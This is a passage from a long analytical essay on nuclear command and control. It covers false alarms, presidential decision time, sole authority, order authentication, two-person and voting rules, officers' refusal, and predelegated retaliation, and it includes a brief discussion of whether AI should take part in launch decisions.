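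NORAD learned about the specific fault behind the November alert. In March 1980 its commander assured the Air Force that strict new safeguards would prevent a repeat. Perhaps they did, since no test data is known to have reached the live screens again. But within three months, a different part of the same computer system caused more false alerts. This is closer to what Perrow would predict, and Brown himself warned Carter to expect another, unrelated malfunction someday. Neither theory specifies how often failures should happen, though, so Perrow's followers can count almost any near miss as a warning and the high-reliability school can count it as a success.

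### Why the record cannot give a success rate

People caught all five false alarms, but this doesn't show that they are good at it, because the record contains only alarms that did not end in nuclear war. Concluding otherwise would be survivorship bias, the error of judging a process only by the cases that came through it.

Even without that bias, five cases are too few to show that people reliably catch false alarms. If people fail to catch a false alarm with probability p, the chance that they catch all of n independent alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. With five alarms, this stays above 5% for any p up to about 45%, so five catches cannot rule out a failure rate of 45% at the usual 5% significance level. A hundred catches in a row would lower that limit to about 3%, which is still dangerously high when one failure could lead to nuclear war.

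The calculation assumes that a failure would have shown up in the historical record. If a failure would have left no one to record it, survivors would find no failures whatever the value of p, and that absence would not be evidence about p. The truth is probably somewhere in between, because a mistaken launch might have led to a limited war with many survivors. How far each alarm progressed is more informative than the fact that it ended well, because steps such as bombers starting their engines leave a record either way.

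Secrecy also distorts the sample. The public did not learn of a minor false alert on 28 May 1980 until decades later. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence", and Blair reported that the warning system kept failing after 1980 without triggering alert measures. The famous cases are mostly those that went far enough to leak, so nobody outside government can say how many alarms people dismissed quickly and correctly.

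The record also cannot show whether officers would recognise a real attack. There has never been one, so an officer who dismissed every alarm without looking at the screen would also have been right every time.

### Orlando's case for disobedience

Orlando, who teaches at Benedictine College in Kansas, uses this history to make an argument about artificial intelligence in "Salvific User Error", published in *Survival* (2026), the journal of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. According to a summary by RTVI, a Russian-language broadcaster, he argues that people have prevented nuclear war by following common sense instead of procedure. In his view, operators' doubt, fear and caution help to keep deterrence stable because they make people stop and reconsider, even though they look like defects. He thinks AI copes badly with unfamiliar situations. He would let it analyse data and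 make systems more reliable, but not decide on a launch.

His examples include the moon alarm and Petrov, but only Petrov's case fits the argument well. Orlando writes that standard procedure required Petrov to report the launches to his superiors, so he departed from procedure when he treated them as a malfunction. Nothing in Wainstein's history suggests that anyone broke a rule during the moon alarm in 1960. In 1979 and 1980, people exposed the error by following the rules and checking the sensors. Departing from the rules can also do harm, as with the crews Feaver described who invented ways around cumbersome safeguards.

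Two other works give reason to doubt Orlando's assumption that the human is the cautious one, though neither was written in response to him. Hill and Gerras (2024), in a series for the US Army War College, ask whether an AI programmed to minimise risk to people might make more compassionate decisions than a human leader with an AI adviser. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), argues that AI need not make escalation more likely, and that its effect may change as people gain experience with it.

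Part of Petrov's reasoning could also go into software. A programmer could easily write a rule that treats an attack by five missiles as implausible, and the machine would apply it on every shift. But someone has to think of the rule beforehand, and the engineers at Thule did not think of the moon. Orlando's argument is strongest for surprises like that one, where a person may notice that something makes no sense without a rule for it.

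But not everyone would notice that a warning looked false, or act on that judgment. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers taught to obey orders. If he was right about them, any of those colleagues on duty in his place that night would have reported an American attack to his superiors.

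## How a leader decides within minutes

If Petrov had reported an attack in 1983, the Soviet leader might have had only minutes to decide how to respond. Most public information about how a leader would use those minutes comes from the United States.

### The time budget

A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine nearer the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. To launch on warning, a country has to fit every step into that time, from detecting the attack to getting its own missiles out of their silos. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the steps minute by minute for a Russian attack.

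| Minutes after the Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's heat |
| 4 | Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the President and call the advisers they can reach |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options, and recommends one |
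| 10 to 17 | The President deliberates; radars detect the missiles between minutes 10 and 15 |
| 17 to 22 | The President gives the order, the Pentagon sends it, and crews check it |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

The President can start weighing a response after about 10 minutes and has to decide by minute 17, because sending the order and launching the missiles takes most of the remaining 13. That leaves 7 minutes to decide. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than 10, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington research group, allows 2 or 3 at best. All three figures assume a missile flight of about 30 minutes, so they must differ in the time allotted to the other steps. Nobody can check them against experience, since no president has ever had to make this decision.

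On Blair's timeline, the President hears the first briefing before any radar has detected the missiles, when the warning depends on satellites alone. In the earlier worked example, an independent radar's agreement raised the chance of a real attack from about 1% to 91%. A president who uses all seven minutes instead of deciding at once will probably learn whether the radars agree. Petrov became sure that his alarm was false only after 23 minutes, 6 minutes past an American president's deadline.

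By the same calculation, the President would have no time to deliberate if the missile came from a submarine. Its flight lasts 15 minutes. Ten minutes pass before the President can start deliberating, and it takes another five after the decision for the first American missile to leave its silo. Officers could save some time by calling the President immediately. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, a study based partly on interviews with former nuclear officials, thinks they probably would in a massive surprise attack.

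Harvey worries most about a quiet submarine close to the coast firing a low-flying cruise missile at Washington, followed immediately by an attack on the missile fields. There might be no warning. He writes that the United States never adequately solved this problem, and he expects other potential adversaries to acquire the same capability.

### When there is more time

A president might also consider using nuclear weapons when no missiles are heading for the United States. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, examined what would make such a decision urgent. If an enemy had used a few nuclear weapons in a regional war, the President might want to respond within hours or days to deter more strikes, but would have no fixed deadline. If the aim was to destroy an enemy's weapons before it fired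 them, the President might have minutes or hours, and intelligence might not show which. Only a president who wanted to launch US missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them would face a definite limit of a few minutes.

A president can also wait for the attack to land and retaliate afterwards. Harvey argues that this is easier now than in the Cold War because a larger share of American warheads is on submarines, which an enemy cannot currently find, and because American land-based missiles carry one warhead each instead of three or ten, which makes them less tempting targets. The danger of waiting is that the attack might kill the president or cut the links to the forces.

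A leader usually has the most time when deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first. Knight-Boyle writes that if a president called the Pentagon's command centre outside a crisis, the officers there could ask questions and bring in senior advisers before doing anything. But first use can also be urgent. Chambers and colleagues give the example of intelligence that North Korea is about to move its missile launchers out of their bases, which would make them much harder to find.

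A crisis can last for weeks and still require decisions within minutes. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020), in *NC3*, expect future nuclear crises to unfold over days, weeks or even months, largely in public, while the warning time for any particular launch gets shorter. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, made a similar point in August 2026. He said that in a regional war, one side could mistake a military move for preparation for an all-out attack, leaving leaders very little time (Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*).

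### The emergency conference

When a warning looks serious, officers set up an emergency conference by secure telephone or video and add more senior people as the evidence grows. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former planner for the Joint Chiefs, told Knight-Boyle that bringing in the President follows a formal procedure. The Pentagon's command centre contacts the White House Military Office, which connects the President. Blair thought the head of Strategic Command might instead ring the President's mobile phone if the two got on well.

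The briefing lasts about a minute on Blair's timeline. The head of Strategic Command covers the threat, the possible responses and their consequences, mainly the number of civilians who would die in Russia. About a dozen other people might be on the line, including the Defense Secretary, the Secretary of State, the national security adviser and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Some have failed to join in time in both exercises and real alerts. Those who do join only listen unless the President asks for their views. Once the President wants to discuss nuclear options, officers convene a separate "nuclear decision conference", where the President can choose a strike and formally order it.

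Chambers and colleagues found that most of the people likely to advise a president had little experience of this procedure. Officers practise it constantly, but cabinet members have other duties. The study also found some improvements. Officers had rewritten the conference scripts to sound more like a conversation and less like an interrogation, and training focused less on a massive attack. The Air Force was also developing a decision-support system to show the President the situation on a screen, because in the shortest crises advisers would probably have to describe it by voice or video.

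### Sole authority and its limits

The President can ask for advice but does not need anyone's agreement. The Congressional Research Service states that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. His part was to help authenticate the order and make sure the President understood what it would do.

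Lawyers usually trace this sole authority to the Constitution, which makes the President commander in chief. Knight-Boyle argues that it comes at least as much from policy and habit. The National Security Council adopted it as policy in 1948, and the Defense Department reaffirmed it in 2024. In 1962, President Kennedy told the Danish foreign minister that there was no logical reason for a president to make the decision, and that "history had given him this power."

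The order still has to be legal. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish military targets from civilians, and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Officers have a duty to refuse an unlawful order. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to discussion and a changed order more often than to a refusal. Kehler similarly thought that an officer who got an unexplained order should tell the President that the military needed more information, rather than say "no".

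That safeguard works best when there is time for the conversation. In a launch on warning there would be hardly any, and an officer would have less reason to object to a prepared option because lawyers have already reviewed it. Critics of sole authority mostly focus on first use for similar reasons. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *No single person should have the power to launch nuclear weapons* (2026) calls for a president to consult congressional leaders before first use, with an exception for an imminent nuclear attack.

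### What planners settle beforehand

Other people have made many of the choices in a nuclear strike before a president sees the options. In April 1945 Truman read a memo written on the assumption that the United States would use the atomic bomb on Japan. The July order listed four cities and cited the approval of the Secretary of War and the Army chief of staff. Knight-Boyle concludes from these documents that Truman inherited most of the decision, although he could have stopped it.

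The process is now more formal and begins with the President, who issues written guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. A new president can keep a predecessor's guidance. The Defense Secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs turn this guidance into more detailed instructions. Military planners then choose targets and decide which weapon to use on each, considering the weapon's explosive power, range and accuracy, and how hard the target is to destroy. Lawyers take part throughout.

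Computers have done much of the arithmetic for matching weapons to targets since the Cold War, though very little is public about the current software. A technical setting can change the options the President is offered, as a simplified example shows. If one warhead has an 80% chance of destroying a missile silo, and warheads succeed or fail independently, two warheads have a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²). Planners who require at least an 80% chance of destroying each silo need 100 warheads to attack 100 silos, but raising the requirement to 90% doubles the number to 200. The larger attack would put far more radioactive fallout on nearby towns, and a president with seven minutes to decide is unlikely to ask which percentage the planners used.

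The finished options go into the "Black Book", which a military aide carries near the President in a briefcase known as the football. Planners update the options, for example by adding new Russian silos and removing dismantled ones. The book contained thick war plans until President Carter complained that they were too dense to use quickly, and the military simplified them. A former aide to President Clinton compared the result to a Denny's breakfast menu.

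A president who dislikes the prepared strike options can ask for a new one. Strategic Command can plan a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but it could not plan one with hundreds of weapons and entirely new objectives in the middle of a crisis. Planners and lawyers at Strategic Command, the Defense Secretary's office and the Joint Staff would review any new plan. That takes time, so in the shortest crises a president would in practice choose a prepared option or do nothing.

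Harvey calls the Cold War version of this decision a "multiple choice test", in which the President would ask which of four retaliatory options to take. A limited nuclear war would be more like an essay test, because the President might want to know whether the launch was authorized, how the conventional fighting was going, what allies were saying and how many innocent people a response would kill. Harvey argues that the communications system, which engineers designed for quick launch orders, cannot carry as much voice, video and data as those discussions would require.

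### Whether the procedure narrows the choice

Blair argued for decades that these arrangements preserve the President's formal authority but leave little room to use it. His timeline shows how this could happen without anyone breaking a rule. One officer describes the threat, presents the options and recommends one. Other advisers stay silent unless asked. The President must choose from a list planners wrote earlier, and a president who takes too long loses the chance to launch on warning. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue in *The Button* that the policy pushes a president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack".

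Paul Bracken, a political scientist, was more concerned with what happens before the President joins the conference. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), he described the American and Soviet warning and alert systems as so closely connected that a precaution on one side could trigger one on the other. Both forces could reach a high state of alert without either leader deciding on war. A leader who joined then would have full authority, but other people's routine actions would already have made the situation much more dangerous.

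Officials and their advisers reply that this makes the process sound too mechanical. Chambers and colleagues describe leaders going back and forth between assessing the situation and developing responses, rather than moving in a straight line from warning to launch. A nuclear strike is one possible result, but not the expected one. A president can always wait. Chambers and colleagues also recommend that conference procedures not push a president to decide.

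The Pentagon's current answer is to offer more options. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, said in August 2026 that the department was looking at "expanding options" and giving the President "decision space" for any escalation (Breaking Defense (2026)). Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that a review of US nuclear forces will recommend more options for limited nuclear war. A new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile is already in development, and Kadlec (2026) told Congress that it would be ready in small numbers in the early 2030s.

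This reply works well for a crisis that lasts several days, when a president could use the extra options and discuss them with people who disagree. It is much weaker for a president with seven minutes, who could spend under two minutes on each of four options, or about twenty seconds on each of twenty. Carter had already found that a longer book could be harder to use. Blair therefore has the stronger argument on launch on warning, at least about how little a president could do beyond picking an option or declining to. It is harder to know whether the procedure pushes presidents towards launching, because none has gone through it in a real attack.

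### Who can decide in other states

Most nuclear-armed states have published something about who can authorize nuclear use, but much less about how that person or group would decide.

| State | Who can authorize use | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | The president, under published doctrine | The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff reportedly have nuclear briefcases too; outsiders do not know whether either must agree |
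| China | Probably the top party leadership, acting through the Central Military Commission | Whether the commission's chairman could decide alone |
| United Kingdom | The prime minister | What would happen if the head of the armed forces objected |
| France | The president | Whom the president would consult |
| India | A Political Council chaired by the prime minister | Whether the prime minister could act alone if the council could not meet |
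| Pakistan | A National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, chaired by the prime minister | How much influence the civilians have; most outside analysts think the army dominates |
| North Korea | Kim Jong Un, under a 2022 law | Almost everything about how he would receive warning and advice |

The evidence is strongest for Britain and France, whose elected governments have openly described their arrangements for decades. It is weakest for China and North Korea, and Israel has published no rule.

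India and Pakistan give the decision to a group, at least formally. A group may be less likely to act on one person's bad judgement, but it takes longer to assemble. The delay matters less for India because its policy is to retaliate only after a nuclear attack, so its council does not have to meet while missiles are in the air. Pakistan has made no such promise. Its leaders would be more likely to face the decision while losing a conventional war, when they might have hours or days.

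Deciding within minutes is mainly a problem for the United States and Russia, though China may soon face it too if it completes the early-warning counterstrike system that the Pentagon believes it is building. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and France keeps most of its weapons there, so neither needs to launch on warning to be able to retaliate.

### The argument over launch on warning

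The idea of firing missiles on warning of an attack is almost as old as the long-range missile. In 1959 the White House science adviser Jerome Wiesner pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its own missiles before the attack destroyed them, according to the National Security Archive. By 1968 an official history of Strategic Air Command was calling a "fire on warning doctrine" the best military answer to Soviet submarine-launched missiles.

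Some officials disagreed even then. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but objected to a policy that would make him do so. Today's critics add that a false alarm could start a nuclear war, since nobody can recall a land-based missile after launch. If the United States gave up the option of launching under attack, a president would have to wait until radar, or the absence of explosions, showed whether the attack was real. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on that option but to keep it available.

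Chambers and colleagues defend the option mainly as a deterrent. They argue that Russia could not be confident of destroying American missiles on the ground if the United States might launch them before they were hit. The short deadline also makes the American response less predictable, which might discourage a Russian leader who hoped to keep a nuclear war under control. They think a massive launch on a false alarm is extremely unlikely, partly because people caught every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision. That record is too short and selective to prove much. They also worry that a president might hesitate and let an enemy fire weapons that an American strike could have destroyed.

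The study's origins may have affected its conclusions. The House of Representatives first asked for a study of reducing the role of launch under attack, but after a compromise with the Senate, Congress instead requested one on increasing decision time. The Pentagon commissioned the work, and most of the people interviewed were current or former officials. The researchers acknowledge that many of their conclusions are subjective.

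Both sides agree that American submarines would survive a first strike. Defenders of the option to launch quickly conclude that a president would feel little pressure to use it, so keeping it does little harm. Critics conclude that the United States would lose little by giving it up, since it could still retaliate.

If a mistaken war and a deliberate one would be about equally bad, the option to launch on warning is worth keeping only if it reduces the yearly chance of a deliberate Russian first strike by more than the yearly chance that it leads to a launch on a false warning. The reduction cannot be larger than the chance of a first strike without the option. If submarines and bombers alone would keep that chance to 1 in 100,000 a year (an invented figure), the option would have to carry a yearly chance of mistaken launch below 1 in 100,000. The better the submarines deter Russia, the harder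 the option is to justify, though it would become easier to justify if Russia learned to find submarines at sea. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the option reduces the chance of a first strike or how likely it is to cause a mistaken launch.

On the present evidence, the critics have the stronger case. The option to launch before warheads land helps only if a Russian leader would attack despite the American submarines but would hold back if the silos might be empty. Such a leader is possible, but false alarms have already happened. Defenders can fairly reply that recent alarms have not come close to causing a launch, and that under several presidents American policy has been to avoid depending on the option.

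Some strategists would go further and scrap the land-based missiles (The Japan Times, 2017). A president would then no longer fear losing them on the ground, but might still feel pressure to give an order early if an attack seemed likely to cut communications with the submarines and bombers. Chambers and colleagues therefore want the United States to protect its command and communications system as well as its weapons.

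## How an order reaches the weapons

After choosing a strike, a president has to get the order to crews who may be underground, under the sea or in the air. The crews must be able to carry out a real order within minutes and recognise a forged one. Most public information about this part of the chain comes from the United States, with some useful detail from Britain.

### Proving who is speaking

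The President has a plastic card, nicknamed the biscuit, with a code that a machine at the National Security Agency generates each day. He uses this code to prove his identity to the Pentagon's command centre. Knight-Boyle explains that the code, often called "the nuclear codes", only identifies the President. The military keeps the codes that authorize a launch, as Blair said in a report on Ideastream Public Media (2017).

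A thief who stole the card would therefore hold no launch codes. Losing the card is more likely to delay a genuine order than to enable a false one, and presidents have lost theirs. Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid his for months. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw his card away with his clothes, and the FBI recovered it from a bin.

### The coded message

Officers at the command centre turn the President's decision into an emergency action message of about 150 characters. It identifies the strike plan and launch time and contains codes for checking the order and unlocking the weapons. The centre could send it about a minute after the President gives the order, and crews would receive it within seconds.

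Crews authenticate the message using a secret shared in advance with the command centre. Each crew keeps a sealed card in a locked safe, opens it when an order arrives, and compares its code with the one in the message. If the codes match, whoever wrote the message had access to the same secret. According to Hays, the codes are also time-sensitive, which makes it harder for an enemy to record a message and resend it later.

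The military sends the message by several routes at once, including ground radio, satellites and aircraft. American missile submarines can receive it while submerged, because aircraft trailing long wire antennas transmit it by very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. The Department of Defense expects some of its links to keep working during nuclear explosions and others to fail for minutes or hours. If an attack destroys the command centres on the ground, officers aboard specially equipped aircraft can take over. The crew of one of these aircraft, the E-6B, can also launch land-based missiles if the underground crews cannot.

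Extra routes make a genuine order more likely to arrive, but they also give an attacker more places to try to insert a false order, which only the codes can stop.

Harvey writes that the United States wants two-way links where possible, partly so that it can recall bombers on their way to a target. But a submarine that transmits may give away its position. Gower, a retired rear admiral and formerly the senior British defence official for nuclear policy, writes in *United Kingdom* (2019) that Britain could not tolerate any system that required its submarines to reply. The British government could send a firing order without getting confirmation that the submarine had received it.

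### Two people, several crews

The United States requires two people to be present for any work on a warhead. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety* (2020), a chapter of its nuclear doctrine, requires each of them to know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. The military screens both people for medical fitness, trustworthiness and competence, and keeps checking them while they hold the job.

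The rules also divide knowledge so that no one person knows enough to complete a critical arming or launch procedure, which Hays calls a split-knowledge arrangement. A Department of Defense directive bars people with Sigma 14 access, a special kind of access to nuclear weapons information, from joining a two-person team that could reach a weapon.

The three American forces apply these principles differently.

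| | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code the crew needs from outside | Launch code | Authorization code | Code for a circuit that prepares the weapons for arming |
| People who must act | Two officers in each of two crews | Reportedly four, including the captain | The aircraft's crew |
| Time from receiving the order to launch | As little as 2 minutes | About 15 minutes | Longer, because the aircraft must fly towards the target |
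| Recall | Impossible after launch | Impossible after launch | Possible until the crew releases the weapon |

Land-based missiles use a voting system. Five crews of two officers control a squadron of 50 missiles. Each crew authenticates the order, enters the number of the strike plan into a computer, and turns its keys at the set time. Turning the keys counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that six of the ten officers could refuse and the launch would still go ahead.

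### Locks, and a navy without them

The permissive action link, or code lock, is one of several controls on American nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's weapons handbook, notes that not every weapon has all of them. Some weapons have a system that lets a person disable the warhead without an explosion. Others automatically damage their own critical parts if someone tampers with them.

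Britain checks its orders about as carefully as the United States does. According to Gower, the prime minister authenticates the firing message, and two approved operators handle it at every stage. On the submarine, two officers other than the captain decode it with separate sets of cryptographic equipment.

But British submarines, which already carry everything they need to launch, have no permissive action links. In 1995 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the new Trident missiles would have coded locks. According to Hansard (1995), the official record of Parliament, the minister declined to discuss the arrangements but said the deterrent was "fully operationally independent". The government disclosed in 2007 that there were no such locks. The UK Defence Journal reports that Britain's air-dropped bombs, withdrawn in 1998, had only a simple key lock like those on bicycles.

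Gower attributes the lack of locks on the submarines to Britain's policy of being able to retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its government. A lock that needed a code from London would defeat that purpose. Without one, the main barrier to an unauthorized launch is that several crew members would have to take part. The submarines do have some physical controls, including a launch key. The Japan Times (2025) reported that Prime Minister Keir Starmer saw where the crew stores the key when he watched a launch drill aboard HMS Vanguard in March 2025. British missiles also normally have no targets loaded and are at several days' notice to fire. That reduces the chance of a hasty launch, but the crew could change that level of readiness.

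Much less is publicly known about locks in the other nuclear-armed states. Participants in the workshop that Hayes and colleagues describe said the United States tried to share the technology with the Soviet Union and later with Russia. The attempts failed, and the two countries have been unable to discuss it since Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

### When machines check people

Officers check the machines during an attack warning, but after the President has decided, much of the checking is automatic. Cryptographic equipment rejects invalid messages, and locks stay shut without the right code.

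The checking continues inside the warhead. Modern American designs have two switches called stronglinks, which keep electrical energy away from the parts that would set off the explosion. Each switch lets energy through only after it receives its own pattern of long and short electrical pulses. One pattern represents human intent, and designers must not store it in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. The other usually comes from sensors that detect the motion of a real delivery. A wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position.

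The first switch can detect only the pattern, though, not the intention behind it, so it would also open for a crew acting on a forged order.

People in this part of the chain still check one another, but mainly to see whether they are following procedure. The Air Force lets commanders depart from a particular safety rule in an emergency, but forbids them to use a nuclear weapon until they receive an authentic order. Once a crew has a valid order, the military wants it to do the same thing every time. According to the Congressional Research Service, Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said the whole system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

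Predictable crews help deter an attack, because an enemy has less reason to hope that some will hesitate. They also help keep the decision with an elected leader instead of whichever officers are on duty. Congress declared in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that artificial intelligence should not compromise the validation of orders or the principle that carrying them out requires positive human actions.

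### What two people and five crews can achieve

Designers like pairs and votes because independent errors rarely coincide. Suppose two people must both turn their keys to launch a weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance (an invented figure) of turning theirs without a valid order. If their errors are independent, the chance that both do so is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

Requiring a second person also makes a proper launch slightly less likely. If each person acts correctly on a proper order 99% of the time, both do so about 98% of the time (0.99 × 0.99).

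Now suppose that there are five such pairs and any two are enough. A proper order fails only if no pair responds or just one does. If q is the chance that a pair fails, here 0.0199, then:

chance that a proper order fails = q⁵ + 5(1 − q)q⁴

The chance that the order fails is about 1 in 1.3 million, so it succeeds more than 99.999% of the time. An improper launch now requires two pairs to go wrong together. There are ten ways to choose two pairs from five, and the chance that any given two go wrong together is 1 in a trillion, so the total chance is about 1 in 100 billion.

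| Who must act | Chance of an improper launch | Chance that a proper order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| One pair | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 50 |
| Any one of five pairs | About 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 320 million |
| Any two of five pairs | About 1 in 100 billion | About 1 in 1.3 million |

The vote makes both kinds of failure much rarer than they are with a single pair. It therefore seems to avoid the conflict in the always/never requirement, though it requires more people.

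But the table assumes that everyone's errors are independent, and they would not be if a forged message passed every check. Each crew would treat the message as real, and at least two of the five would launch more than 99.999% of the time. If the probability of such a message arriving were 1 in a million, the chance of an improper launch would also be about 1 in a million, which is 100,000 times the figure in the last row. Training the crews to respond more reliably would make a launch on the forged order even more likely.

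This could happen without any person or machine on the receiving end malfunctioning. Participants in the workshop likewise said that complex systems in general can have a catastrophic accident even when no component has failed.

Errors can also be linked in less dramatic ways. Two officers on the same shift can talk each other into a mistake, and all five crews may have learned the same wrong procedure. The estimated success rate is also too high if crews share communications. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack cut off the whole squadron, a proper order could not succeed more than 99.9% of the time, however many crews there were.

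Weapon designers face the same difficulty with stronglinks. If a weapon is in an accident before anyone has entered the signals that enable it, American rules allow no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear detonation. Designers typically use two different stronglinks with different patterns, so that a flaw that defeats one should leave the other working. The military cannot make its crews differ in this way, because they must all respond to the same order.

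### Room for refusal

American officers must refuse unlawful orders and obey lawful ones. Disobeying a lawful order can bring up to five years' confinement in peacetime and the death penalty in wartime. An officer who refuses to launch must therefore be right about the law to avoid punishment, often with very little information.

A missile crew has almost no basis for that judgement. The officers can verify that a message is authentic, but they do not learn why the President gave the order or whether an attack is coming. Feaver told the Senate that the military presumes an order is legal if it comes from the proper authority through the chain of command. Knight-Boyle concludes that preventing an unlawful launch depends on the senior officers at the command centre and the head of Strategic Command, who can see the warning data and question the President.

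Kehler, the former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he could not imagine those officers simply carrying out an illegal order, though he accepted that it was theoretically possible. Weaver, the former planner, worried more about a president who behaved erratically during a war than about one who ordered a strike on an ordinary day. In his example, a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if it saved 170 million Americans. The president would have to show a lawyer that it would save them, which depends on intelligence and predictions that a crew underground never sees.

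Senior officials have sometimes tried to add a safeguard. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, alarmed by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In the last days of President Trump's first term, General Milley told officers to call him about any nuclear order. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the authority to block an order, and officers further down the chain had no duty to wait for their approval. The legal scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, whom Knight-Boyle quotes, think any solution that relies on military disobedience without clear legal backing is unreliable.

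Voting makes refusals even less likely to stop a launch. In another invented example, each of the five crews has a 50% chance of refusing an order, and they decide independently. The squadron would still launch about 81% of the time, because the launch fails only if at least four crews refuse. Refusals would be more effective if the crews shared a reason for doubt, such as an order that arrived when there was no sign of a crisis.

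Two retired British officers have argued in public about what a submarine captain should do. Robert Forsyth was second-in-command of a Polaris missile submarine in the 1970s and was responsible for its "permission to fire" key. In *Speaking notes for CWGC Seminar*, he said he would have withheld permission if he had any reason to think the order was for a first strike. He accepted the job on the understanding that he would fire only in response to a Soviet nuclear attack. In the openDemocracy article *It is the Trident submarine captain, not the UK PM*, he asked whether today's captains know why they are firing, at whom, and whether it is lawful.

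Gower denies that captains would be in legal jeopardy for launching a first strike, according to The Ferret's *Trident commanders ‘not legally responsible’ for nuclear attack*. Forsyth replied that this puts them in an "impossible position", since a captain who obeys without question could be guilty of a war crime. Gower's account of the firing message supports Forsyth on one point, since it lists coded targets, the launch time and any special instructions or limits, but no explanation of why the prime minister wants to fire.

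Forsyth has the stronger argument about conscience, because a captain who turns the key is responsible for a deliberate act. His refusal, however, would work as a safeguard only if he had some other way of knowing that the order was for a first strike. The military could send crews more information, but they could not independently check it, and the extra time might prevent a genuine order from arriving. A crew's refusal is therefore a weak protection against a president who has made a terrible mistake. A launch officer would have only a short coded message that had passed every check, with no clue like the one Petrov had, that an attacker was unlikely to send only five missiles.

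## Retaliation arranged in advance or triggered by machine

Launch crews need an order to act, so an attack that killed a country's leaders and cut their links to the forces might prevent retaliation even if every missile survived. Strategists call this decapitation, and it does not require nuclear weapons. Bulin reports in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 military officials in February 2026.

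Nuclear-armed states that fear decapitation arrange retaliation in advance. They must decide how their forces will know that the leaders are gone and how much discretion the survivors will have. The table lists these arrangements from the most human to the most automatic.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | Who or what then acts |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions, United States, 1959 | A commander judges that a listed attack has happened and cannot consult the President | The commander, using his own judgement |
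| Letters of last resort, United Kingdom | A submarine captain concludes that an attack has destroyed the government | The captain, following the prime minister's letter |
| Nuclear law, North Korea, 2022 | An attack endangers the command system | Probably officers carrying out a prepared order |
| Perimeter, Soviet Union, 1985 | Sensors detect explosions and the lines to the leadership are dead | A small duty crew, then automatic rockets |
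| Fully automatic design, Soviet Union, never built | Computers find that an attack has happened | Computers |

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower gradually gave American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. In the mid-1950s he approved their use to defend American territory against air attack, and in May 1957 he signed a broader authorization. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) published the detailed instructions that followed. The heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, could order nuclear strikes after certain kinds of attack if they had no time or no means to consult the President. Their authority ended as soon as they could reach him or his successor.

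Besides decapitation, the list of attacks included a major assault on large American forces abroad, whether or not the attackers used nuclear weapons. Burr points out that if Soviet-led armies had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower tightened the drafts so that no one would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation", and he wanted only six or seven commanders to read them. He also worried that they might pass the authority down, for example to the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, according to the National Security Archive. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied Pacific Command for the RAND Corporation, later reported that its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had given similar authority to his own subordinates. The command's link to Washington failed for part of every day,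 even though losing contact with the President was supposed to be a sign of catastrophe.

The instructions included some checks. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* shows that the Atlantic commander had to follow a set procedure to authenticate a nuclear attack on the United States. He also had to warn bomber crews that he might recall them.

Kennedy and Johnson seem to have kept Eisenhower's arrangements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*. Unnamed sources told the newspaper in 1998 that some elements still existed. Whether any remain today is not publicly known.

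### A letter in the submarine's safe

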